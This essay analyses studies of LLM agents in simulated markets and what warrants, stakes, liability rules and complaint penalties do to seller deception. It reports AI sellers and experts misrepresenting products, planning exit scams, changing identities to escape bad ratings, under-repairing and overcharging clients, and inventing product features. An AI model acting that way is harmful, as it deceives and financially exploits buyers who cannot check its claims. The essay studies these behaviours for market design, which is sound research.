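*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. The market fixed all prices, so sellers couldn't undercut one another.

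| Product | Cost to make | Price | Value to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Poor | $2 | $3 | $4 |

An honest sale of a good product earns the seller $8 − $4 = $4, and an honest sale of a poor one earns $1. Selling a poor product as a good one earns $8 − $2 = $6 and leaves the buyer $4 worse off.

In one version of the market, buyers could only leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, sellers could also stake $8 on the claim that a product was good, and buyers could challenge the claim for $1. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and left the buyer $3 ahead.

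Let p be the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim. A warranted lie then earns 6 − 8p on average, so it pays less than an honest sale if

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

In general, p times the stake has to exceed what the seller saves by making the poor product.

This comparison covers single sales, but sellers also had a production budget of $18 a round, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Per dollar of production cost, a good product earns $1 and a warranted lie earns (6 − 8p)/2 dollars. A seller that can sell everything it makes therefore gains from lying until p reaches about one half. It can also leave off the warrant and keep the full $6 if someone still buys.

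### Fewer lies without lost stakes

The results below are averages over five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Good products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from 17% to 4% of the products sold as good. But sellers in the market with warrants made $84 from 14 fakes, exactly $6 each. That figure and the buyers' total add up only if nobody collected a stake. The remaining fakes may have had no warrants, or buyers may not have challenged them. In either case, sellers can't have learned from losing stakes that lying was unprofitable.

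The comparison is also unfair to ratings. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller interested only in profit would have sold only fakes, without warrants, in both versions. Ten such sellers would have sold 900 fakes per run. The GPT-4o sellers were far more honest than their incentives required, and the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 looks like a response to the description of the rules in their prompts. Their written reasoning fits this explanation. They often wrote about repairing their reputations when there were only ratings, and more about quality and truthful marketing when there were warrants.

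Some of the extra profit came from making more products. Sellers used about 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone and 92% with warrants. It isn't clear why warrants would have this effect when everything sold anyway.

Lei and colleagues then opened a chat channel for sellers and, depending on the test, posted news of higher platform fees, rivals cutting their prices or an urgent loan payment.

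| Message to sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made little difference to the number of fakes in the price-war test, where results varied by seven or eight fakes from run to run. Seller profit and buyer benefit were still higher with warrants in all three tests. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins. But prices in the market were fixed, so sellers read a message about a price war that did not change what they earned.

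The ratings-only column is more surprising, because sellers with a chat channel and bad news sold fewer than 10 fakes per run, compared with 45.8 when they had neither. Warrants alone produced a smaller drop. If other features of the simulation affect deception this much, five runs can't reliably estimate how much warrants reduce it.

### What sellers planned and what they did

In a ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also interviewed each seller every round, without storing the answers in its memory. Each question offered two choices. When asked to imagine that the market would close after this round and delete their reputations, sellers always chose to sell poor products. When told that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, they chose to start again under a new identity in 63.4% of answers. Sellers said they would exploit buyers' ignorance at the start of the market in 43.4%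 of answers, cut prices to build a reputation quickly in 23.2%, and exploit the delay before ratings appeared in 16.2%.

The agents gave these answers to hypothetical questions, and their prompts made profit their sole objective. The re-entry question also assumed a history of fraud that a seller might not have. In practice, the ten sellers changed identity 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. They listed 131.6 fakes per run, about a quarter of all listings and far more than in the ratings-only runs used for the comparison with warrants.

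Sellers didn't fully carry out their exit plans either. In the comparison runs, their prompts showed when they had reached the last round. If all ten had switched to poor products, they would have sold no good products in that round, but they sold at least 13 on average.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, which may exploit the rules more thoroughly or follow instructions more faithfully. The same ten sellers also stayed in the market throughout each run and nobody copied the richest, so any change in their behaviour was adaptation, not selection.

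### Human buyers and the price of certainty

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, report that staked claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 human participants. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same team, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models, but the working paper describes seven bots that followed fixed strategies. One was always honest and warranted every claim, another always cheated, and a third sold good products for two rounds before switching to poor ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about buyers than about how AI sellers respond to warrants.

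Half the participants bought from a market with ratings alone, and half from one that also had warrants. In each of seven rounds, they could buy up to three of seven products. Warranted products cost $12 instead of $10.

In the market with warrants, a warranted product sold about 0.31 more units per round than an unwarranted one. An unwarranted product there sold 0.19 fewer units than similar products did in the ratings-only market, while a warranted product sold only about 0.12 more. Much of the advantage of warranted products therefore came from sellers without warrants losing business, which is the kind of shift in sales that selection requires.

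Warrants also helped sellers get started. Products with warrants made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner than those without warrants in the same market, and 1.8 rounds sooner than products in the ratings-only market. A new seller with money to stake might therefore avoid some of the disadvantage that newcomers otherwise face.

Buyers were worse off overall. They had the same budgets but paid 20% more for warranted products, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake. These challenges always failed and lost them their fees, because an automatic referee that knew the true quality settled every dispute.

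By the working paper's calculation, a seller loses money on a warranted lie only if the stake times p, the probability of losing it, exceeds the price minus the cost of the poor product. With a $12 price and a $2 cost, the stake must exceed $10 even if every challenge succeeds. The experiment's stake was $8, so a caught liar still made $2. That was less than the $6 an honest seller made on a warranted sale, so lying on a warrant was still the worse choice.

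### When buyers depend on the seller's diagnosis

Buyers of some services, such as car repairs, can't tell what they need even after they have paid. Economists call these services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four clients. Half of the clients' problems are big and half are small, and only the expert can tell which. A big repair costs the expert $6 and fixes either kind of problem. A small repair costs $2 and fixes only small ones. A client gains $10 if the repair works. An expert can cheat by doing a small repair when the client needs a big one, or by charging for a big repair after doing a small one.

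In the longer simulations, the same agents traded for 16 rounds. There were no public ratings, so "reputation" meant that clients could recognise experts they had used before. Experts given no goal chose too small a repair for 99.8% of big problems without reputation and 86.7% with it. Those told to maximise their own earnings chose too small a repair every time, with or without reputation. In an earlier experiment with people playing almost the same game, the figures were 73% without reputation and 64% with it. The AI clients chose experts mainly by price and kept returning to those who cheated them, which gave experts little reason to improve.

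Erlei and Meub also tested a liability rule that forced experts to fix the client's problem. Under this rule, every client entered the market in single-round markets and no expert made an inadequate repair, though selfish experts still overcharged. A real market could enforce such a rule only if someone could check whether the repair had worked.

Telling experts to care only about fairness reduced inadequate repairs to less than 5% of big problems. Whether operators would keep such experts depends on what they earn:

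| Average profit per expert per round | No stated goal | Told to maximise own earnings | Told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients can't see which repair they got | $2.04 | $1.31 | −$0.01 |
| Same, with reputation | $2.17 | $1.57 | $0.93 |
| Clients can see which repair they got | $0.69 | $0.54 | $0.85 |
| Same, with reputation | $0.87 | $0.85 | $1.15 |

Fair experts earned the least when clients couldn't see which repair they got, and the most when they could. If operators copied profitable experts, fairness might spread only where clients can check the work. This is an extrapolation, because all four experts in each market had the same goal, and a selfish expert might still do well among fair ones.

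### A penalty based on complaints

A platform that can't verify claims may still receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a rating penalty based on complaints, with no money at stake. The experiment used four language models. In each market, 30 merchants wrote listings for real products and could invent features to attract buyers. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features merchants added were false, despite instructions to be honest.

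Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the penalty ignores complaints up to an allowance. Above that, a merchant's rating falls by

strength × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − allowance).

The middle factor makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the penalties without an allowance.

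The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They invented much less only when software responded to a fall in their rating by adding a note to their instructions that told them to reverse their latest change. When this note was permanent, false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. The merchants apparently needed help connecting their lost sales with their lies.

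Selection doesn't require agents to make that connection. If low ratings cost dishonest merchants more sales than their false claims won them, merchants with a reminder in their prompts would earn more, and operators would have reason to copy them. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since their merchants did not reproduce.

### What stakes would select for

None of these experiments copied successful sellers, but their payoffs suggest which traits would spread. If 40% of warranted lies in TruthMarketTwin cost the seller its stake, lying would earn an average of $2.80 per sale, compared with $4 for honesty. Copying the more profitable type of seller would then spread honesty.

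Luck could still mislead operators who decide too soon. After five sales, about a third of liars would be ahead of an honest seller because they had lost at most one stake, but after 20 sales only about 5% would be. Putting stakes on many small claims rather than a few large ones therefore reduces the problem in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where copying the top earner favoured careless laboratories that had escaped detection.

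Stakes also favour richer operators. Where buyers insist on an $8 warrant, an operator with $80 can have ten jobs open at once and one with $8,000 can have 1,000, even if their agents are equally good. If the market holds each stake for a 30-day challenge period, the smaller operator can do about ten jobs a month, but with a one-day period the same $80 supports about 300. A longer period gives clients more time to find errors but gives richer operators a larger advantage.

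Third, stakes discourage difficult work. Suppose a careful translation agent makes a serious error in 2% of standard contracts and 30% of old handwritten deeds, and loses its $8 stake each time. If every job pays $4, it averages $3.84 on contracts and $1.60 on deeds after losses. Unless deeds pay at least $2.24 more, agents that refuse them will earn more and spread. Agents could also protect their stakes by making vaguer claims, since "professional quality" is harder to disprove than "omits no clause".

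Finally, stakes reward skill at disputes if the referee makes mistakes. With TruthMarketTwin's $1 fee and $8 stake, a client profits from challenging honest work if the referee wrongly upholds more than one challenge in eight. Some clients could do this routinely to earn money. Mistakes in the other direction benefit dishonest sellers. Even if buyers challenge every lie, lying pays better than honesty for a seller that wins more than three-quarters of its disputes. Selection would then favour agents that argue well, keep records that flatter them or tailor their work to the model acting as referee.

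### When nobody can verify the work

A stake can still work if clients can't judge quality themselves but can pay for a reliable test. With a $1 test and an $8 stake, a client breaks even on testing when one warranted claim in eight is false. A seller breaks even on lying when clients test one claim in four. The market could settle at those rates. Doubling the stake would halve both rates, because the seller would pay the client twice as much for each lie a test detected.

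Tests of expert work usually cost more than that. If a bilingual lawyer charges $200 to check a contract, a client who sees a 10% chance of a serious error will pay for the check only if the error would cost more than $2,000. Even a $1 test would cost 100 times the median x402 payment.

If no test can distinguish good work from bad, stakes don't help honest sellers, and selection favours liars whether or not clients challenge claims. Suppose clients challenge every claim and the referee decides by tossing a coin. Each seller loses an average of $4 per sale, which reduces the honest seller's profit from $4 to nothing and the liar's from $6 to $2. If clients challenge nothing, the liar keeps its $6 and the warrant makes its claim look more credible.

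Complaints fail for a similar reason. Suppose 5% of satisfied clients complain by mistake, and the platform ignores complaint rates of up to 7.5%. By Yang and colleagues' formula, if 80% of misled clients complain, a seller can mislead about 3% of its clients without penalty. If only 10% complain, as might happen when clients buy translations they can't read, the seller can mislead half of its clients.

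Operators could limit warrants to things software can check, for example that every numbered clause of a contract appears in the translation. Selection would then favour complete translations, but it would favour accurate ones only if the agents that leave nothing out also tend to get the meaning right.
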